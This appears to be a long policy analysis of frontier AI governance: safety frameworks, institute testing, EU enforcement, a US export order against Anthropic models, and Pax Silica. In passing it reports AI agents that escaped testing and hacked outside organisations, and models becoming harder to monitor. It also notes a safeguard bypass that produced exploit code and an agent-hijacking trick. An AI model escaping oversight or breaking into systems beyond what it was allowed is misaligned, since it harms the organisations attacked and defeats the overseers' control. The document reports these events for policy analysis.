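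That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the eight companies without one included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI).

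METR also checked what the twelve frameworks contain.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

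All twenty companies had promised thresholds, but by this count fewer than half delivered them. The companies were more willing to promise safeguards than to say when they would stop.

A framework can include an element and still commit the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the weakness was avoidable.

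The lowest marks explain why outsiders find it hard to hold companies to these documents. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, or wrote that they "may consider" a pause. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would let the industry lower its standards together.

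These scores should be read with caution, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices and the researchers judged documents, not behaviour. A company might do more or less than it promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, and proposes that independent reviewers check. By May 2025 only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. The external audits in September's White House accord could eventually provide the same evidence, if the companies published the results.

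A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that, among their earlier pledges, developers had done best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Weight security is expensive, and customers can't see it. Eleven of the twelve frameworks now include a commitment to it, so it deserves more checking than most other parts of the frameworks.

Companies can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not make a more capable model safe enough, but on 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with a more flexible one. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.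 Both claims may be true, but the company with the highest-scoring framework had weakened that framework's most important clause, and nothing in the Seoul commitments could stop it. METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development predates this change.

The pledges still seem to have had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so those frameworks are not evidence that the pledges worked. Nine of the other seventeen signatories published one within about a year and a half of the summit, many around the February 2025 deadline. Some might have done so anyway, since customers and investors were asking similar questions and lawmakers were drafting rules. But the new frameworks are better evidence of influence than anything the governments' declarations have produced.

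The frameworks have also influenced legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the frontier AI laws of California, New York and the EU. Companies showed that a written safety policy was practical, and legislators then required one. But California can fine developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a legal reason to promise less and to word their promises loosely. Legislators could reduce that incentive by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU has partly done.

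### Shared testing

A company judges for itself whether it has kept a pledge, whereas a government institute can test the company's model. Governments agreed in Seoul to connect their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain coordinates the network. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

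The members have published three joint exercises. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make up facts when summarising a text. They found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the score.

The second exercise, which Singapore led in early 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The teams wrote or translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They used another AI model to grade the answers and found that people still had to check its grades. The safeguards varied by language and were often somewhat weaker outside English. That is useful for a country such as Kenya to know, and an English-only test would miss it.

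The third exercise, in mid-2025, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The teams mainly studied how to test agents and did not aim to rank the models.

The exercises have therefore improved testing methods more than they have changed models. They give the institutes practice in reproducing each other's results, which any common standard would require. But no member government had agreed to act on a bad score, and developers had already released the two models used in the language tests in a form that cannot be withdrawn. There is no public sign that a developer delayed or altered a release because of a joint exercise.

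Individual institutes have had more direct effects. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws would have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports led to changes. OpenAI served the same product to customers in many countries, so the fixes also protected people outside the United States and Britain.

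These are the best-documented cases of outside scrutiny changing a frontier product, but they are a biased sample, because the company chose to publicise them and the flaws were easy to fix. If CAISI or the British institute found, a week before a launch, that a model gave real help to someone making a pathogen and that fixing this would take three months, it could warn the company and its own ministers but could not stop the launch. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that almost none of the evaluation bodies set up by governments had the power to act on their findings. The EU's AI Office is the main exception.

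The institutes' lack of power may also help them get access, because a developer has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to a body that cannot block it. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2024. Tanner and colleagues add that it is unclear whether these evaluations will connect with the separate access scheme under Executive Order 14409, in which CAISI's parent agency only has to be consulted. If American testing moves to intelligence agencies, other members of the network may see less of it.

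China is not a member of the network. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched its own initiative to pool tests and expertise from around the world. The two groups could still develop similar testing methods, but neither would have much reason to trust the other's results.

### When one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad without any treaty. Companies may follow a European rule everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several, and having paid for it, they may ask other governments to impose it on their competitors. Bradford gives five conditions:

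- The regulator's market is too valuable for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the skills and powers to enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those of other large markets.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Investors, by contrast, can take their money elsewhere.
- Companies find it impossible or expensive to treat that market separately.

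The EU meets the third and fourth conditions for frontier AI. Its market is large, but companies can delay or withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept new Llama models from European users and blamed uncertain regulation. The EU is weaker on enforcement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety.

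The last condition causes the most disagreement, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Christoph argued in 2026 that companies can comply with AI rules market by market, which they could not do with data protection rules. To follow the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal information, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documentation. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that a company that signs the code ends up applying it worldwide because building a different model for each market would cost too much.

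The disagreement depends on whether offering a different service outside Europe would cost a company more than it saves. To use invented numbers, suppose a company could save $20 million a year by leaving a safeguard out of its service outside Europe. If this only requires separate documents costing $1 million, the company will probably leave the safeguard out. If it requires training and testing a second model at a cost of $200 million, the company will keep the safeguard everywhere.

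The code's safety measures fall on both sides of this line.

| Measure | Could a company limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Documents for the AI Office | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes, though any repair may help everyone |
| Filters that block dangerous questions and answers | Yes, by the user's location |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No, if it sells the same model everywhere |
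| Safety training | Only by training a second version |
| Protection of the model against theft | No, because a thief can use a stolen copy anywhere |

Christoph is right about paperwork, which makes up much of the AI Act. Iradukunda has the better argument about the most dangerous capabilities, and Christoph largely concedes it. He makes an exception for frontier models, where European rules might require changes to the model if the EU specifies them early enough. Filters are an important gap in Iradukunda's argument. Developers rely on them to block questions about weapons, but filters run separately from the model, so a company could switch them off for users in countries that do not require them. The company would save some computing costs but risk a scandal.

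When a company tests a model for Europe, any dangers the tests reveal are also known to it when it sells the model in Brazil or Japan. It may still do nothing about them there, but it can no longer claim ignorance, which could matter in a lawsuit.

### Who signed the EU code of practice

Independent experts drafted the EU code of practice for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way. Signatories can prove that they comply with the Act by following the code, and companies that refuse to sign must prove it by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

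The code of practice had 26 signatories at first, according to Euronews. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller companies to which the safety and security chapter does not apply, because it covers only the most advanced models. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

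Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest as overreach. Meta refused the whole code and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the initial list of signatories. The code has attracted most of the leading American developers, including some that stayed away from the Paris Declaration in November 2026. Developers had a stronger reason to sign the code than the declaration, because if they refused the code they would still have to satisfy the same law, without its help.

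Companies that sign the EU's code agree to define measurable tiers of risk and to write a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had versions of both before the experts began drafting the code, so their signatures don't prove that the EU changed their behaviour. Part of what looks like European influence over American companies began as the companies' own policy. Mistral and IBM are a better test because they had done less. Both signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by December 2025. Under the code, they must give one to the AI Office if they have a model that counts as a systemic risk. If either has done so, the law achieved what the Seoul pledge did not, but the document could remain confidential.

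### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, noticed that the office had moved from a cooperative approach to expecting companies to have their documents ready. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered security and copyright. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on other companies' models.

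The first serious test of the EU's AI Act concerns the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into outside organisations' systems. The Commission is investigating, and it is unclear whether the act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and a model under test may not be on the market yet. If the act does not apply until release, it would not cover one of the dangers it was meant to address.

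In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what each company had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The work in question is done largely in California, but the EU can ask about it because the companies sell in Europe, and it can fine a company that gives false answers.

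The Commission has not yet announced a fine or ordered anyone to change a model. Its procedure for fines was still a draft in October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the office would normally have five years to impose a penalty, but each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would keep slow investigations from expiring, and it suggests that the Commission expects some of them to be slow. A frontier model may be obsolete long before a case about it ends.

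The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results independently. Without that ability, the office could more easily catch a company that failed to file a document than one that filed a misleading document.

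### What the evidence shows so far, and how to get more

Government testing has the clearest measured effect on products, because specific flaws disappeared after institutes reported them. The effect is small, and it comes from individual institutes working with willing companies, not from the network's joint exercises. The Seoul commitments measurably changed what companies published, but much less is known about whether they changed how companies behaved. European law has made companies answer questions they could have ignored under a pledge. It is still unknown whether the law has made any model safer outside Europe.

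Researchers could test part of the Brussels effect fairly cheaply by sending the same several thousand dangerous requests to a model from accounts in France, the United States and Brazil and comparing the answers. Equal refusal rates would show that the company uses the same safeguards everywhere, but not that the EU was the reason. To test whether it was, researchers would have to run the comparison before and after a new EU requirement takes effect. If safeguards improved in all three countries at once, and improved less in models that their developers do not sell in Europe, the requirement would be the likely cause.

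A first order from the AI Office to change a model would be even more informative. The company could retrain the model for everyone, as Iradukunda's argument predicts, or add a filter for European users, as Christoph's predicts. It could also withdraw from Europe, which would show that the European market matters less to developers than EU officials assume.

The missing evidence on whether companies keep their pledges is inside the companies. An independent reviewer could pick ten promises from each framework and check whether staff kept them during the latest release. The sample should include some expensive promises, such as protecting model weights, because companies have little reason to break cheap ones. The OECD's next review of the Hiroshima reports could help if it counts how many companies name a specific risk, the measure they took against it and the result. Each testing institute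 could publish how many serious problems it reported, how many the developer fixed before release and how many the developer left alone, which would show how much the institute is limited by having no power to act.

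## Whether the United States is a dependable partner in a coalition

Most government testing institutes can only warn a developer about a dangerous model. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take one off the market within hours, using a letter that barred all foreigners, including allies. A government considering a US-led coalition as a way to get American models has to judge how often the US government would use that power, and against whom.

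### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong protections against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos has fewer protections and was available only to a small group of organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws under Project Glasswing.

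Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. In Axios' *Scoop*, an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

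At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

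The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

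Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a power to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order covered every foreigner, so a Canadian hospital needed the same licence as a Russian spy agency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second ground odd for an order that broad, because it concerns only a defined list of countries.

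It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, and the model never leaves the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because Commerce does not count sharing finished software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

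An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on it, and a future administration could issue a similar one.

### How serious the danger was

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the flaws it knew of were minor and already public. When the company later repeated the test, every other model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, the order denied allies a capability that China already had.

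Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government has not published evidence that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts.

### How access returned

| Date | What changed | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
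| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreigners | Nobody, after Anthropic shut both models down |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts "certain trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | Chosen US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the licence requirement for both models | As before, until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Anyone could use Fable 5; foreign partners still waited for Mythos 5 |

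Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic's announcement included no similar promises to allied governments.

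### What allies asked for at Évian

The G7 summit in Évian opened three days after the order. Diplomats discussed a scheme to exempt "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, so they could use the models to strengthen their cyberdefences. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, says delegates raised the idea mainly with Lutnick around the opening dinner. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* quotes the White House as saying it had "an open line of communication with our allies".

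At the G7, President Macron said he expected progress within weeks on broadening access to American AI. He argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment (Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). But the leaders announced no scheme. In their joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

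Allies did not press the United States about the suspension in public. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told Politico that it "wasn't addressed head-on" at the lunch where American executives called for a US-led coalition. The leaders talked instead about how much their supply chains depend on each other. Ursula von der Leyen even praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

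The exemption of 26 June was for "trusted partners", which were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A French power company still could not use Mythos 5, although a French engineer employed by one of the American organisations could use it again.

Access for allies widened after that, though unevenly. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Washington in early July as swinging between export controls and broader access through Project Glasswing. Later that month, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. The government's "trusted partner" programme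 now gives companies access before a model's public release, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about how it works.

### Did the order push allies towards independence?

European officials quickly used the order to argue that Europe needed its own technology. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, called it further proof that the EU had to be able to act on its own terms (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, said it showed "tech sovereignty was never abstract". He still wanted Europe to cooperate with the United States, but from a position of strength.

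Allies' fear of depending on American technology, and most of their spending on alternatives, predate the order. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), published by the Atlantic Council on 1 June, already described allies' worry that Washington might use a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic agreement, and linked it to the EU's plans for its own AI computing centres and cloud services. The G7 Research Group lists several programmes for independence from American technology, worth hundreds of billions of dollars in total, but these include the EU's InvestAI, which dates from February 2025, and France's PROQCIMA, a quantum computing programme from 2024. The order gave supporters of these programmes a better argument, but European governments still disagree about how much they are willing to pay.

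The order did not drive allies away from American projects either. On 25 and 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined the American-led Pax Silica. At the same meeting, Tanner and colleagues report, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. But a country risks little by signing a non-binding declaration, and its signature is weaker evidence of trust than a decision to run its national health service on American models would be.

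### Britain's testers lose access and get it back

The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official explained to Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to the institute.

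The request became public on 24 September, two days after Trump met Andy Burnham at the United Nations. By 11 October the administration had reversed it, and developers could again share models with the British before release, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

This smaller episode is in some ways more informative than the June order. Officials did not cite an emergency or a newly discovered bypass. Britain is one of America's closest allies, and its institute had a working relationship with both companies, but the institute still lost early access. It regained that access within weeks.

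### A bad leader or a missing procedure?

Ten days after Trump's executive order disclaimed any compulsory licence for AI models, the Commerce Department imposed one under a different law, without warning allies. Critics can argue that a government willing to cut off its allies so suddenly cannot lead a coalition that depends on access.

The US government's quarrel with Anthropic makes the government's behaviour even harder to predict. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company before the June order, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated as vindication. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. If access depends partly on how a company gets on with cabinet members, a foreign government cannot estimate its risk of losing access from the technology alone.

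Defenders can reply that the order is the best evidence so far that Washington will restrain an American developer. Weeks after Trump called off the signing of a voluntary testing scheme, his administration blocked a model that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people. A coalition with safety rules needs a leader that will enforce them on its own companies. In this view, allies suffered because nobody had agreed on a procedure for exempting them. Lutnick was discussing exemptions within days, and the restriction lasted eighteen days.

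The defence is right about American power but weaker on safety. The order barred only foreigners from using Fable. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using a version that the government considered too dangerous for foreigners. A shared safety rule would have stopped the release everywhere until the company fixed the problem. Anthropic eventually improved the filter for all users, so the order gave foreigners some protection too.

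The September request also weakens the claim that allies lacked only a procedure, because Britain had one and the White House interrupted it. Still, officials gave much the same reason both times. In June an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. In September the stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

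This looks like a policy of giving the United States access first. Allies can plan for a delay more easily than for a permanent ban, and a few weeks without the newest model would hardly matter to most offices. The delay is more serious for cyberdefence. Repairs to widely used software help everyone, but a German bank also runs its own software, and it cannot use the model to search that software for flaws until the US government allows it. Meanwhile, attackers may get a similar model elsewhere.

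### What the order does to the value of membership

The June order mainly raises *p*, the chance of losing access, in the earlier condition for joining a club, (1 − *p*)*a* + *s* > *c* + *o*. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with access (*a*) worth 6, safety (*s*) worth 1 and a compliance burden (*c*) of 4.

| Situation | *p* | Outside offer (*o*) | Value of joining | Cost, including the lost offer | Decision |
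|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighteen days without access every year | 0.05 | 2 | 6.7 | 6 | Joins |
| One-in-four chance of a lasting cut-off | 0.25 | 2 | 5.5 | 6 | Stays out |
| One-in-ten chance, but a better alternative | 0.10 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | Stays out |
| One-in-four chance, with half the loss compensated | 0.25 | 2 | 6.25 | 6 | Joins |

Eighteen days is about 5 percent of a year, and the state in the first row would still join even if the United States did the same thing every year. That row also overstates the loss, because Anthropic's older models kept working. The disruption in June is not enough to rule out a coalition.

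Governments are more worried about a long cut-off during a dispute over something else, such as trade or territory. The events of June are little direct evidence of that risk, because Washington was worried about hacking and wanted nothing from its allies in return for access. But governments did see how fast the United States could act. A government that used to put the chance of a lasting cut-off at one in ten might now put it at one in four, which would be enough to keep it out of a coalition.

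The order can also raise *o*, the value of staying outside. If it leads Europeans to build better models of their own, or to rely more on Chinese ones, they have less to gain from a club. In the third row, a slight rise in *o* halves the risk the state will accept, from one in six to one in twelve.

Pax Silica's growth fits the same calculation. If the burden of joining is 0.5 instead of 4, a state with an outside offer of 2 will join despite up to a three-in-four chance of losing the same benefits. Governments can sensibly sign a declaration that requires little of them, even with a partner they do not trust much. A coalition with compulsory testing and export controls would require more, so they would need more confidence in Washington.

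The June order put allies, neutral countries and adversaries under the same ban. If that happened again, coalition members would lose a privilege they had earned, just when they most needed it. Exempting members from such bans would help the coalition more than a promise never to restrict a model, and would still let the United States act against a real danger.

### Signs of change in Washington

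American policy moved towards both cooperation and regulation in the autumn. In addition to the reversal on British testing, Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The June scheme was voluntary, but the task force cannot punish companies that fail to report unless a law gives it that power. Trump has also told CBS that he does not mind guardrails, though he said in September that he was reluctant to add any. Such inconsistent remarks give other countries a poor basis for planning.

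Proposals in Congress could last longer. After an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another company, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) points out that a person who did what the model did would have committed a felony. According to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026), legislators also criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" handling of AI. Support from both parties improves a bill's chances, but Congress has yet to pass any general law on frontier models.

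The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. It would settle much of the legal doubt about orders like the one in June, probably in the government's favour.

A law that let the government shut down a dangerous model would make the United States a more credible enforcer of safety rules, and a law that clarified its power to control remote access would make another cut-off easier to defend in court. Neither would necessarily help allies, but they would benefit if Congress also limited these powers. Rozenshtein wants Congress to adopt meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic, which has an interest in predictable rules, wants any use of a power to block releases to follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

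### What a reliable promise would need

A developer's written guarantee of access, such as Leicht proposed, cannot override an export order, so the US government has to make the guarantee itself. It could start by exempting named allies from licence requirements for AI models, as it already does for many other sensitive goods. For emergencies, it could agree to give allied governments its reasons in confidence and to limit how long American organisations may have exclusive access to a model. With a limit of thirty days, for instance, allies would know the longest they might have to wait.

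A later president could cancel such an agreement, and the Commerce Department could rewrite its own exemption. An act of Congress would be harder to undo. It could require evidence of danger, written reasons, prompt court review, and equal treatment for allies that meet agreed security standards. Congress would almost certainly include an exception for national emergencies. If the president alone could decide what counted as an emergency, the law would not have prevented the June order.

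Compensation could make up for an imperfect guarantee. In the last row of the table, the state still sees a one-in-four chance of losing access, but it joins because it would recover half the loss. The United States could compensate allies with money or let them keep a secure copy of an approved model for their hospitals and power grids. American officials would probably resist the second option, since a copy abroad is easier to steal.

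Outsiders can already measure one part of American reliability by counting the days between American organisations getting each new model with strong hacking abilities and allies getting it. A short, steady delay over several releases would support the view that June was a failure of procedure. A release during a serious trade dispute would be the best test. Allies who got that model on schedule would have much better evidence of reliability than any statement from Washington. If officials used the delay to extract concessions, the critics would be right about the United States as the coalition's leader.

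## Whether democracy is a workable condition of membership

A coalition that controls access to chips and models needs a rule for admitting members. Supporters of a democratic coalition would require at least the founding members to be democracies. The United States already leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that does not require its members to be democracies.

### What a democratic test would add

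Members of a serious AI coalition would share secrets, such as an unrepaired flaw that a model has found in a widely used operating system. A government will share these more readily with a partner whose intelligence agencies answer to courts and a parliament. The Five Eyes, probably the closest intelligence partnership in the world, consists of five democracies (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). But these countries have worked together since the Second World War, and that may matter more than their being democracies. In September 2026, the White House interrupted Britain's early access to new American models, even though Britain is both a democracy and a longstanding partner.

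A better argument for the test is that courts and a free press expose governments that break their promises. In 2022 Greek journalists reported that someone had infected a colleague's phone with Predator, a commercial spyware program. The government denied using Predator but admitted that its intelligence service had tapped an opposition leader's phone, and the head of the service resigned. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, a secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

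Requiring members to be democracies would also keep out many of the governments most likely to use AI for repression, but the test is crude. India has shut down the internet more often than any other country with competitive elections. Israel's defence ministry approved exports of the Pegasus spyware, which foreign governments used against journalists and dissidents. The United States would fail Amodei's condition on bulk purchases of personal data.

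Democracies have their own weakness as partners, because a new leader may drop a predecessor's commitments. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, three years after Barack Obama negotiated it. Voters are entitled to change their country's policy, but a coalition of democracies has to expect such reversals.

### Pax Silica, the coalition that exists

Pax Silica began in Washington in December 2025, when the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed a short declaration (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so even the founding group would have failed a strict democratic test. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). India, Finland, Sweden and the Philippines followed,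 and Norway became the fourteenth on 6 May.

Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU joined at the June summit. That brought the signatories to 24, made up of 23 states and the EU. ITIF counted 25 by August, and Italy, Paraguay and Portugal appear to have joined since June.

The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", screen investments, resist unfair dumping and protect sensitive technologies. The declaration covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to data centres and frontier models. The signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but they do not guarantee it. Their stated basis for cooperation is "trust, technological complementarity, shared interests" and a commitment to prosperity. The declaration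 does not mention democracy, elections or human rights, and it does not require models to be tested.

Complementary assets explain most of the membership. The Norwegian Government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* describes the aim as cooperation among countries with "complementary expertise and resources". GovCon Exec reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, welcomed Norway for its sovereign wealth fund and critical minerals. By the same logic, the Netherlands brings ASML, Chile copper and lithium, Panama its canal, and the Gulf states money and energy. El Salvador has no comparable asset, so good relations with the Trump administration probably count as well.

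Some democracies that are clearly valuable to the supply chain have a lesser status. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, presumably because most members do not recognise it as a state. Estonia became an observer, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). France has not signed in its own name and had previously called the pact colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to European "tech sovereignty", which usually means depending less on American suppliers.

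It is still unclear what members of Pax Silica get in return. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March that some observers call the group a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in chip production. In *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia expected members to gain advanced chips, American AI and some relief from export controls. Yet the June order against Anthropic's models applied to people from member countries just as it did to everyone else. Safety advocates get little from the group either, since the AI statement signed at its June summit favours growth over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

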